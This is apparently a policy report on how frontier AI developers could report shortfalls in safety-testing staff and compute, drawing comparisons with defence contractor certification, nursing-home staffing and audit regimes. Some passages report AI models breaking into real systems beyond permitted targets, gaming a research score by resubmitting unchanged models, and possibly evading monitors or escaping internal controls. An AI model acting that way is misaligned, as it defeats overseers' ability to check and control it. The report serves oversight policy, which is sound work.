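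A Level 2 company with a few minor gaps can get conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110. With few exceptions, it can postpone only one-point requirements, and the status expires if it doesn't close the gaps within 180 days. A Level 1 company has to meet all 15 requirements from the start. A regulator could adapt conditional status for AI developers with a shortfall.

Contractor A, with its score of 75, wouldn't qualify for conditional status. It would first have to meet the four five-point requirements and the three three-point ones, which would raise its score to 104. It could then bid for contracts while it worked on the remaining six. Its final status would last three years from the date of its conditional status, so taking the full 180 days to finish wouldn't extend the certificate.

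### The shortage of assessors

Outside certification needs far more assessors than the private sector has been able to supply. In a March 2026 report that Smith describes, GAO found 92 authorised assessment firms for about 80,000 contractors that needed Level 2 certification, or about 870 contractors per firm. Even if the work were spread over three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, which is more than one every working day.

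*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were 103 assessment firms by May. Payam Pourkhomami, who runs an IT company, told Host that roughly 1% of the companies needing Level 2 certification had it. This is one executive's estimate, but it is consistent with the small number of assessors.

GAO found that the department hadn't documented what it would do if the assessors couldn't meet demand. One option was to waive the requirement for some contractors, but GAO warned that relying on waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. The department agreed to assess the risks.

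Authorising firms faster could let in bad assessors. In a 2025 audit of 11 assessment firms, the inspector general found that two had been authorised without signing the required background agreement and code of conduct, according to Wiley Rein's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* (2026). The missing paperwork shows that the vetting had gaps, though it doesn't mean that the firms did poor assessments.

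The vetting also takes up scarce government staff time. DCMA, the agency that manages defence contracts, says its assessment centre is the only body authorised to assess both the private assessment firms and Level 3 contractors. The same centre carries out the government's Medium and High assessments, so approving private assessors leaves its staff less time to check contractors such as LOGZONE.

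### Costs and the 2026 suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC, four months before it was due to start. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that self-assessments would continue but contractors would not need the planned outside certification. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to the department. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) gives an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs.

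Lyndon Lattie, who owns a five-person company, told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee. The quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). A contractor that already had to meet the 110 requirements would need to spend some of that money even without certification.

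Lattie wanted the department to mark sensitive information more clearly so that fewer companies would need expensive protections. He said the department's own task force had reached the same conclusion, and he didn't ask for weaker standards. Another witness, Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said that subcontractors doing specialised work such as heat treatment need technical drawings, and that her company can't just remove the sensitive parts. If those subcontractors can't afford the security, the supply chain could lose them.

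SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review and that over half supported the pause. Contractors had an interest in avoiding the cost. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, argued that nothing could replace third-party checks, but it also had an interest in the outcome.

In September the department told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. In October its task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but the suspension was still in place during the November hearing. Until the suspension ends, the department is relying on self-assessments and selected government checks, with ten basic security standards as a practical benchmark, according to McGuireWoods (2026).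 Suppliers still face the threat of a lawsuit, but legal action is slow. MORSE settled more than four years after submitting its score, and LOGZONE settled nearly five years after submitting its own.

Some large contractors may keep requiring certification from their suppliers despite the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, a cybersecurity firm with its own certified assessors, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were undecided (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). A small supplier could still have to pay for an outside assessment to keep its biggest customer.

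## What the cases share, and what an AI developer's report should contain

The table sets the reporting duties of Army units, nursing homes, listed companies and defence suppliers beside OpenAI's pledge and the AI laws.

| Case | What they report | Requirement | Recipient | Who checks | Penalty for concealment | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge | Nothing regular; OpenAI promised 20% of its compute | OpenAI's own promise | The public | Nobody | None | Outsiders couldn't tell what the 20% meant or whether safety work received it |
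| EU Code of Practice | Resources given to each model's testers | "Adequate" resources | AI Office | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Developers can leave out what testers requested and didn't get |
| US state laws | Safety frameworks, incidents and risk from internal use | Mostly the developer's own framework | The public and state agencies | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | No explicit duty to report safety resources |
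| Army units | Personnel, equipment, its condition and training | Official list for each type of unit | Senior officers | Army software and GAO | Military discipline | Some officers gave false reports, and known shortages persisted |
| Nursing homes | Paid hours for each job and day | Residents' needs and a daily minimum for registered nurses | CMS, which publishes the data | CMS auditors | Lowest staffing rating | Many homes overstated staffing on the old form; CMS didn't use the new data to enforce the minimum |
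| Listed companies | Material weaknesses in financial controls | Controls that would catch a material error | Investors | Auditors, at larger companies | Fines and prison for knowingly false certification | Most companies later found to have had weaknesses had reported none |
| Defence suppliers | A cybersecurity score | 110 security requirements | Defense Department | Government assessors, for some suppliers | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties | Some scores were far too high |

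In three of the four older regimes, someone other than the reporting organisation sets the requirement. In the fourth, managers of listed companies judge for themselves whether their controls are adequate. AI developers are in a similar position under the EU Code and the state laws, which is a bad sign because many listed companies failed to report weaknesses in their controls.

Payroll and supply records show what an organisation has but not what it needs, so an AI developer's report should explain the developer's needs in more detail than its resources.

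Shortfalls often went unfixed even when they were reported honestly, as with the Navy's expired certifications. A developer that reports a shortfall should also have to state the date by which it will fix it, and what it will hold back until it does.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has few settled standards for staffing or testing. Researchers have studied for decades how many nurses a nursing home needs, but nobody has established how many weeks a competent test for biological risk takes. The tests are also changing. After its models broke into real organisations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. A list of required tests written before the incidents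 would probably have omitted this challenge.

There are also far fewer AI developers. CMS can compare about 15,000 nursing homes and pick out the unusual ones. If four AI developers spent 8 person-weeks on a test and a fifth spent 20, a regulator couldn't tell from the average of 10.4 which of them was right. A standard based on the industry average could also be too low if every company was under pressure to release quickly. But a regulator with five or ten reports can read all of them and question the people who wrote them, which would be impossible with 80,000 defence suppliers.

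Reports on AI also go out of date faster than reports on nursing homes. Nursing homes file their staffing hours up to 45 days after each quarter, so the oldest figures can be about 19 weeks old when regulators receive them. A developer that releases six model versions a year would have released about two more in that time, so its report needs to cover the coming quarter as well as the last one.

### What existing proposals measure

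Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Four are relevant to safety resources. The table uses Chan and colleagues' ratings for feasibility and sensitivity.

| Measure | Source of the figures | Feasibility | Sensitivity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount by team and seniority | Personnel records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | How many people the work needs |
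| Researchers' time by activity | Software that classifies what is on their screens | Moderate | Low to moderate | Mental effort and work away from a computer |
| Compute by activity | Labels on computing jobs | Moderate to high | High | Whether a team asked for more |
| Capital share: compute as a percentage of research spending | Company accounts | High | Moderate | Whether a rise reflects automation, higher prices or waste |

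Chan and colleagues designed these measures to track automation rather than shortfalls, so the measures don't include a required level of staff or compute. Suppose a testing team spends $4 million on staff and $6 million on compute, a capital share of 60%. If its compute bill doubles, the share rises to 75%. The team may have automated some tests or may just be paying more for chips, and in either case it could be short of people.

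For confidential reporting to governments, they suggest compute by activity and capital share, and two measures of how AI systems are used and how they misbehave. Their list leaves out headcount and researchers' time, but a regulator looking for a shortage of evaluators would need both.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026; separate from the paper on access for external evaluators) proposes 15 questions about models that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as writing the code that trains their successors. The questions cover the models' capabilities and uses, the safeguards, and the company's governance. One is how much of the company's internal inference these models use, and another is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

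The answers could reveal a shortfall if the developer also had to state its target. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 changes a week, and the developer's own policy calls for experts to review 600 of them, but they review only 300. The developer could accurately report a review rate of 30% without revealing that it was 300 reviews short.

Charnock and colleagues believe developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could use the published record against them if their claims proved wrong. There is reason to doubt this, because some defence suppliers filed inflated scores in a government database, and some listed companies that had disclosed their weaknesses were sued.

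### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to release six model versions a year. It tests each in five risk areas, and each area takes 12 person-weeks:

required = 6 versions × 5 areas × 12 person-weeks = 360 person-weeks

It has ten evaluators, who work 44 weeks a year after holidays and sick leave. They spend 60% of their time testing and the rest on other duties, such as designing new tests:

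available = 10 evaluators × 44 weeks × 60% = 264 person-weeks

The shortfall is 96 person-weeks, or 27% of the requirement. Each evaluator supplies 26.4 person-weeks a year, so the developer could close the gap by hiring four more.

But this calculation assumes that the work arrives evenly through the year. If two versions arrive together and the developer wants to release both within six weeks, it needs 120 person-weeks of testing, or 20 evaluators working full-time. Its ten evaluators provide the equivalent of only six full-time. They can complete 36 person-weeks, which leaves a shortfall of 84 person-weeks, or 70%. Hiring four more evaluators would still leave a shortfall of 58%.

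If the developer had all ten evaluators drop their other duties for six weeks, they would supply 60 person-weeks, enough to test one version. The developer would have to hold back the other version for another six weeks, and nobody would design new tests in the meantime.

The totals can also hide a shortage of specialists. Each risk area needs 72 person-weeks a year. If only one of the ten evaluators is qualified to test for biological weapons, that area gets about 26 person-weeks and is 63% short. If the developer then hired four hacking specialists, its total would rise to about 370 person-weeks, slightly above the requirement, but the biological shortfall would not change. An Army-style rule, in which the worst area determines the overall rating, would reveal the shortfall.

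The result also depends heavily on the estimate of 12 person-weeks. If the developer lowered that estimate to 8.8, the requirement would fall to 264 and the annual shortfall would disappear without anyone doing more testing.

### The report field by field

The table shows how this developer might complete a report. The dates and the refused request are invented.

| Field | Contents | Example entry |
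|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Planned tests, the resources each one needs, dates and reasons | 360 person-weeks for the year, including 120 between 1 March and 11 April |
| Resources available | Staff time, compute, secure environments and usable tests | 264 person-weeks for the year, including 36 in those six weeks |
| Shortfall | The gap for each resource and risk area, over the year and at the busiest time | 96 person-weeks for the year and 84 at the peak |
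| Cause | Why the gap exists | Two releases at once, and too few evaluators |
| Interim restriction | What the developer will hold back or limit | No release or internal research use of the second version until its tests are complete |
| Remediation plan | Actions, deadlines and a responsible executive | Hire four evaluators by 1 September, then keep releases at least eight weeks apart |
| Refused requests | What staff requested and received, with dates and reasons | Four evaluators requested on 12 January; none approved, to save money |
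| Early-report events | Changes that require a new report before the next deadline | Another release in the same period, or the loss of a test environment |

The people who will run the tests should write down what they need before managers set the budget. Otherwise the testers may base their request on what they expect to get. The developer should also report how much staff time the same tests took last time. If the previous version took 14 person-weeks per area, an estimate of 8.8 for the new one would need a good explanation. The old figure shouldn't be binding, since evaluators may have become faster or may have rushed the previous tests for lack of time.

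A developer should report its available resources in units that match the work. For staff, it should report hours spent on safety tests rather than the number of people with "safety" in their job title. A simple timesheet could separate testing from other work, so a regulator wouldn't need the screen-tracking software that Chan and colleagues suggest. For compute, the developer could report chip-hours on a named type of chip, with monitoring and testing listed separately. It should also list any tests that nearly every new model passes, since having staff available to run them adds little.

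The cause matters because it determines the remedy. With more money, a developer can fix a shortage of chips within a quarter if there are chips to rent, but it may not be able to find a qualified virologist in that time. If the cause is the release schedule, the developer can fix the problem by changing a date.

An interim restriction should cover internal use as well as sales, because a model withheld from customers could still sabotage research or escape from inside the company. Until the tests are complete, the developer could limit the model to low-risk tasks or have people approve its actions. The restriction should be specific enough for a regulator to check whether the developer has followed it, so "additional caution" would be too vague.

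The report should compare how far the company met safety teams' requests with how far it met other teams' requests. If safety teams received 40% of the compute they requested and other teams received 45%, the company probably had too little for everyone, but if other teams received 90%, it had chosen to put them first. Managers might respond by discouraging written requests, so the report should also include the evaluators' original statement of what they needed, which they would have to write anyway.

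Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. They leave the definition of a significant change to later work. For safety resources, the law could require a new report after specific events: a 20% fall in available testing time, the closure of a test environment for more than a week, or a release date being brought forward. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. If its last regular report had been at the start of that month, the regulator would have had outdated information until the end of September.

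Too many early reports would take up evaluators' time and make the shortage worse. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal to base each report's length on how much the risk has changed, so that a company whose situation is mostly unchanged can refer to its last report. They haven't estimated the cost of the disclosures they themselves propose, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the system.

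### Safety work that also improves the product

Some research is hard to classify as either safety work or product development. Kolt and colleagues note that the most advanced alignment techniques are both a model capability and a way to reduce risk.

The developer could report work that serves both safety and capabilities as a separate category. Suppose that of 100 units of research compute, 6 go to work that is only about safety, 4 to work that serves both purposes and 90 to capability research. Safety's share is then between 6% and 10%, and a regulator can use that range without settling every disagreement about how to classify the work. Anthropic's approach, which counts work as capability research if it advances both equally, gives only the lower figure.

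Companies may still disagree about what belongs in the middle category. It can help to ask whether a company would have paid for the work if it had no safety concerns. It probably would have paid for a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, as ordinary product development, but probably not for a study of whether a model is hiding its abilities. The answer will sometimes be a guess, because it depends on what managers would have done in different circumstances.

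This problem matters less when a developer reports a shortfall than when it reports a share of compute. If the requirement is "test version 4 for hacking ability", the regulator can ask whether the developer finished the test, regardless of how the developer classifies the work. The same is true of monitoring. Broader safety research has no obvious finishing point, so a developer can report how much compute it used and which requests for compute it refused, but it can't calculate a meaningful shortfall.

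The simplest way to include contractors is to count everyone's hours on a named task and list outside staff separately by employer. This would also show when several developers are relying on the same people. If a testing company has 100 person-weeks available in a quarter and three developers each report 60 from it, the reports total 180, which is 80 more than the company has. A regulator could notice this only by comparing the three reports.

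### When AI does the safety research

Headcount becomes less informative as AI systems take over more of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study involving Anthropic, tested how far this could go. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards.

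For each problem, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After an AI monitor approved the code, the copy trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests, and the copies shared what they had learned. Chen and colleagues also used a hidden test to stop the copies from tailoring a method to the public ones, and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

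The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on the hidden test. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The comparison favoured Claude because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Claude's best method for deception was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that AI can produce promising methods for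 people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five copies working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips that trained the smaller models, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Giving Claude a human idea as a starting point didn't improve its results. The cost difference matters for reporting because a company could reduce its safety staff and still do more of this kind of research.

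But people had chosen the problems and the tests. The study covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to research where success is hard to judge. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported involved cheating, but they acknowledge that a model trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

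Checking the work could become the new bottleneck. If a person spent 30 minutes on each of the 1,601 attempts, the review would take about 800 hours, or 20 person-weeks. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor instead, which saves time, but people still have to decide whether to trust the monitor. Chan and colleagues expect that human work could become more valuable before full automation, so headcount might rise.

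In the worked example, suppose AI cuts the time for three of the five risk areas from 12 person-weeks each to 6. The annual requirement falls from 360 person-weeks to 252, and the developer's ten evaluators have enough time. If checking the automated tests takes another 3 person-weeks in each of those three areas, the requirement is 306 and the developer is still 42 person-weeks short. It should therefore report how many hours its AI systems worked, how many hours people spent checking them, and its evidence that the automated tests find as much as the old ones. Headcount is still useful because it helps show whether the developer has people to do the checking.

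### What should follow from a reported shortfall

A government could require disclosure alone, set a minimum level of safety spending, or make permission to proceed depend on closing the gap.

Under disclosure alone, the developer in the example could report its shortfall and release both versions on time. The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows the right amount of testing. Regulators could collect a few years of figures before setting standards, and developers would have less reason to lie because an honest answer wouldn't delay a product. Preparing the report might also lead managers to notice a gap, as seems to have happened at some small companies when they first had to assess their financial controls. The main argument against it is that known shortages lasted for years under the older regimes. If the reports are confidential, the developer doesn't face public pressure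 either.

The best-known proposal for a minimum is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024). It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. This was an appeal rather than a draft law, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that government could require companies to use a set percentage of their compute for safety research, preferably where others can see it, and another percentage for serving customers.

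A quota is simple, and it protects safety work when competition puts pressure on the budget. It also doesn't require regulators to know in advance how productive the research will be. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, one chosen before knowing how well safety research works did almost as well as one chosen afterwards, except when safety work also improved capabilities.

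The model assumes that safety research reduces danger, so it can't show that a quota would work in practice. In one scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety, and moving more of it early on, reduces this to 51%. The same change reduces an assumed 25% chance to 14%. Gan presents these as results of a scenario rather than estimates of the real risk.

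The strongest objection to a quota is that a company can meet it without completing the tests that matter. Suppose the developer in the example spends $1 billion of its $3 billion research budget on safety. At $10,000 per person-week, the missing 96 person-weeks would cost $960,000, or less than 0.1% of that safety budget. The developer could meet the quota by spending the whole $1 billion on other safety research, or by relabelling work it already does. A quota may still help with long-term research, where there is no list of tasks to complete, but it is a poor way to fix a specific shortfall.

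Under conditional permission, the developer could release the first version but would have to hold back the second until the tests were complete. Bengio and colleagues support a much broader form of this for exceptionally capable systems, in which governments would be ready to license development and to halt it until adequate protections were in place. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Crossing one would trigger incentives to move resources into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models.

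The best argument for conditional permission is that it holds back the activity that makes a shortage dangerous until the shortage is fixed, much like keeping a Navy ship in port until its crew is certified. It also lets the developer choose whether to hire evaluators, rent chips, automate a test or postpone a release. The US defence cybersecurity programme used a similar approach for minor gaps, giving suppliers 180 days to close them.

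But it also gives developers the strongest incentive to hide a shortfall. A low estimate of the testing needed might get a valuable product released sooner. The regulator would need enough expertise to challenge that estimate quickly. If the regulator were short of staff, safe products could wait in a queue, or officials might start granting waivers. In Gan's model, delay also has a drawback besides lost sales. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it prolongs exposure to the dangers of the models already in use.

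A narrower rule would make a model's release depend on specific tests instead of staffing levels. The developer could release a model once it had finished the tests it had listed for the most severe risks. The regulator could focus on whether the list was adequate and whether the developer had completed it. A developer with too few evaluators would have to release fewer models or hire more people, but the government wouldn't have to decide how many it needs.

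## How a regulator could check the reports

Holding back a model until its tests are complete works only if the regulator can check whether the developer completed them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to confirm or disprove a developer's safety claims. This method suits claims about resources because paying people, running chips and launching tests all leave records.

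### Checking each claim against records

The developer in the worked example claimed ten evaluators, 264 person-weeks of testing time and a shortfall of 96 person-weeks. An inspector could check figures like these in several ways.

| Claim | Records to check | What they can prove | How a company could get round them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Payroll, organisation charts, timesheets | Who worked there, when and in which team | Give product engineers safety titles |
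| Safety compute | Job-scheduler logs, cloud invoices | How many chips ran and for how long | Label product jobs as safety work |
| Completed tests | Timestamped test runs | Which model the testers ran, when and how often | Run a weak version of the test |
| Shortfall | Testers' original requests, managers' replies, interviews | What staff asked for and what they got | Discourage written requests or choose who gets interviewed |

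Payroll data exposed overstated staffing in nursing homes. At an AI developer, the same data would show that the ten evaluators were employed, but not whether they spent 60% of their time testing. To check that, an inspector could compare their timesheets with records of the testing, such as the runs each person launched and the transcripts they reviewed. An evaluator who reported six months of testing but launched no runs might have been designing new tests, in which case there should be drafts of them.

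The main record of compute use is the log from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for a 90-day quarter. Its cloud invoice should cover 21.6 million chip-hours. If the jobs in the log add up to only 18 million, the other 3.6 million were either idle or missing from the log. The invoice is good evidence because another company issued it. A developer with its own data centre has no such invoice, so the inspector would have to work from its electricity bills and the number of chips it bought. Neither shows what the chips were doing. To find out, the inspector has to read the code for some of the jobs labelled "safety".

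A test log should identify the exact version of the model, the settings, the number of attempts and the start and end times. Otherwise a developer could test an early, weaker version and report the result as if it applied to the one on sale. The developer could also send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs each week, so that later tampering could be detected. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the logs' contents, and changing even one entry would produce a different code. It can't show whether the entries were true when they were made.

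Claims about shortfalls are the hardest to check because they depend on what people needed. Written requests are the best evidence, and interviews can fill in what nobody wrote down. Interviewers should ask specific questions, such as which test the team dropped and who decided to drop it, because general impressions are much less useful. For example, Infobae reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was reviewing the pace of the company's research, treated those answers as very weak evidence.

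*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team examined Anthropic's training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The review shows that a developer can open such records to outsiders. METR was measuring the speed of research, but an inspector looking for a shortage of testers would want much of the same material.

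### How many entries to check

A developer may log tens of thousands of test runs in a quarter, and nobody can examine them all by hand. Random sampling makes the job manageable:

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of checks)

If 10% of the runs are misreported, a check of one randomly chosen run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 22 such checks all miss it is 0.9^22, or just under 10%, so 22 checks find at least one false entry about 90% of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on whether the developer logged 5,000 runs or 500,000.

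The calculation assumes that the inspector picks runs at random, that the developer can't predict which ones, and that the inspector recognises any false entry among them. The last assumption is the weakest, because spotting a mislabelled job or a feeble test takes expertise. If inspectors recognise only half of the false entries, 22 checks have a 68% chance of finding one, and it takes 45 checks to restore the 90% chance.

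Sampling from the log can't reveal runs that the developer left out of it. Inspectors should therefore pick jobs from the scheduler and look for them in the report, as well as checking a sample of the report's entries against the scheduler.

Random sampling works poorly for rare problems. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for unauthorised access to real systems and found six cases. A random sample would have needed about 45,000 runs for a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% of a company's entries were false, the inspector would need 230 checks for the same chance of finding one. A small sample is good at catching a company that routinely inflates its figures, but it could easily miss a single skipped test for biological weapons. For the most severe risks, the inspector should therefore check every required test.

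One false entry may be a clerical mistake. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the company look better and sometimes worse, so the inspector should check whether most of the errors favor the company.

### When honesty pays

Suppose that admitting a shortfall costs a company an amount C, mainly because it has to delay a release. If it conceals the shortfall, the regulator finds out with probability p, and the company then bears C as well as a penalty F. Concealment has an expected cost of p × (C + F). Honesty is cheaper only when:

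F > C × (1 − p) ÷ p

| Chance of discovery | Minimum penalty if admitting costs $50 million | Minimum penalty if admitting costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million | $90 million |
| 25% | $150 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

The American state penalties are far too small for the larger case. If a state added a resource report to its law and kept the $1 million maximum, it would need a 98% chance of discovery to make honest reporting the cheaper choice. With the $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois, it would need 94%. The EU's maximum is large enough, though the Commission might impose much less. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the €600 million maximum would outweigh a €50 million delay if the chance of discovery were about 8%. Article 101 of the AI Act allows such fines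 for false or misleading answers to a formal information request, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove that the testing itself was inadequate.

The formula also assumes that a company caught concealing a shortfall still pays the full cost of the delay. But by then it may have sold the model for a year and kept the profits. If the penalty is all it loses when caught, F has to exceed C ÷ p, which is $62.5 million at an 80% chance of discovery instead of $12.5 million. A regulator could reduce this problem by making the company give up what it earned from the early release. Bad publicity lowers the penalty needed because it adds to the company's losses, particularly if the company is about to sell shares to the public.

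Raising the chance of discovery looks more practical than raising the penalty. If a regulator inspected a third of all developers each year and found 90% of the concealment at those it inspected, the chance of discovery would be 30%, and the penalty for a $50 million shortfall would have to exceed about $117 million. If it inspected every developer, the chance would be 90% and a $5.6 million penalty would be enough. There are few enough frontier developers that inspecting all of them each year is feasible.

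Governments can also lower C, the cost of honest reporting, by keeping reports confidential and letting a developer choose how to close a gap. If C is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 80%, the necessary penalty falls to $2.5 million, which is within the range of the current New York and Illinois laws.

### Leniency for companies that correct a report

A company that has already filed a false report must choose between confessing and staying silent. Suppose the delay costs $50 million, the penalty is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 50%. Confessing would cost $150 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $75 million, so the company stays silent. If the regulator cuts the penalty to $10 million for companies that come forward, confessing costs $60 million and becomes cheaper than staying silent.

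If the company could wait until inspectors arrived and still get leniency by confessing, it would pay $60 million half of the time and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost would be $30 million, less than the $50 million it would have paid by being honest from the start, so leniency would encourage false reports. The regulator should therefore offer leniency only to companies that confess before they learn of an inspection or a complaint, and within a short period of discovering the error, such as 30 days. MORSECORP, which took 11 months to correct its cybersecurity score, would have missed that deadline.

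Leniency should reduce the penalty but leave any restriction on the model in place, since the missing tests still haven't been done. A company that asks for leniency every year should stop receiving it. A regulator that promises leniency also can't protect a company from private lawsuits. American listed companies were more likely to face such lawsuits if they had disclosed weaknesses before correcting their accounts. Without some legal protection for the disclosure itself, a cautious lawyer may still advise a company not to disclose.

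### Who should do the checking

Auditors, evaluators working inside the company, government inspectors and whistleblowers each have access to different evidence.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Whatever the contract or law provides | The company usually pays them | Strong on records; few can judge AI tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially close to an employee's, but set by the company | Some refuse payment, but they need the company's permission to stay | Strong on AI tests |
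| Government inspectors | Whatever the law lets them demand | Independent of the company, but exposed to political pressure | Few AI specialists so far |
| Whistleblowers | What they see in their own jobs | They depend on the company for their pay, and some may have grievances | Strong on their own team's work |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing. It calls for auditors to examine a whole company rather than a single model, with access to its compute allocation, governance records and staff. An inspector would need much the same sources to check a resource report.

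Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. An auditor at the second level might well catch a developer that had relabelled some jobs, but couldn't promise to catch one that had forged a consistent set of logs.

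The paper's proposed safeguards for independence include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and the regulator could choose the auditor. An "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation would check the quality of audits. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from mandatory audits, though the proposals would also restrict how they operate.

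Audit conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions under which it remains valid. An auditor might confirm that a developer has enough testers for two releases this quarter. If the developer adds a third release, that finding should lapse automatically.

Whistleblowers can reduce the number of checks a regulator needs. An inspector who doesn't know where to look needs dozens or hundreds of random checks, but a tip about a particular test may require only one, so it is especially damaging if employees are afraid to talk to outsiders. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated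 with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A reporting law could state that employees may always disclose resource records to the regulator and its appointed auditors.

### What the embedded evaluators have delivered

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

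The idea addresses a weakness in earlier evaluations, in which outsiders usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in them, such as monitoring that misses some uses of a model.

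Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argued that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

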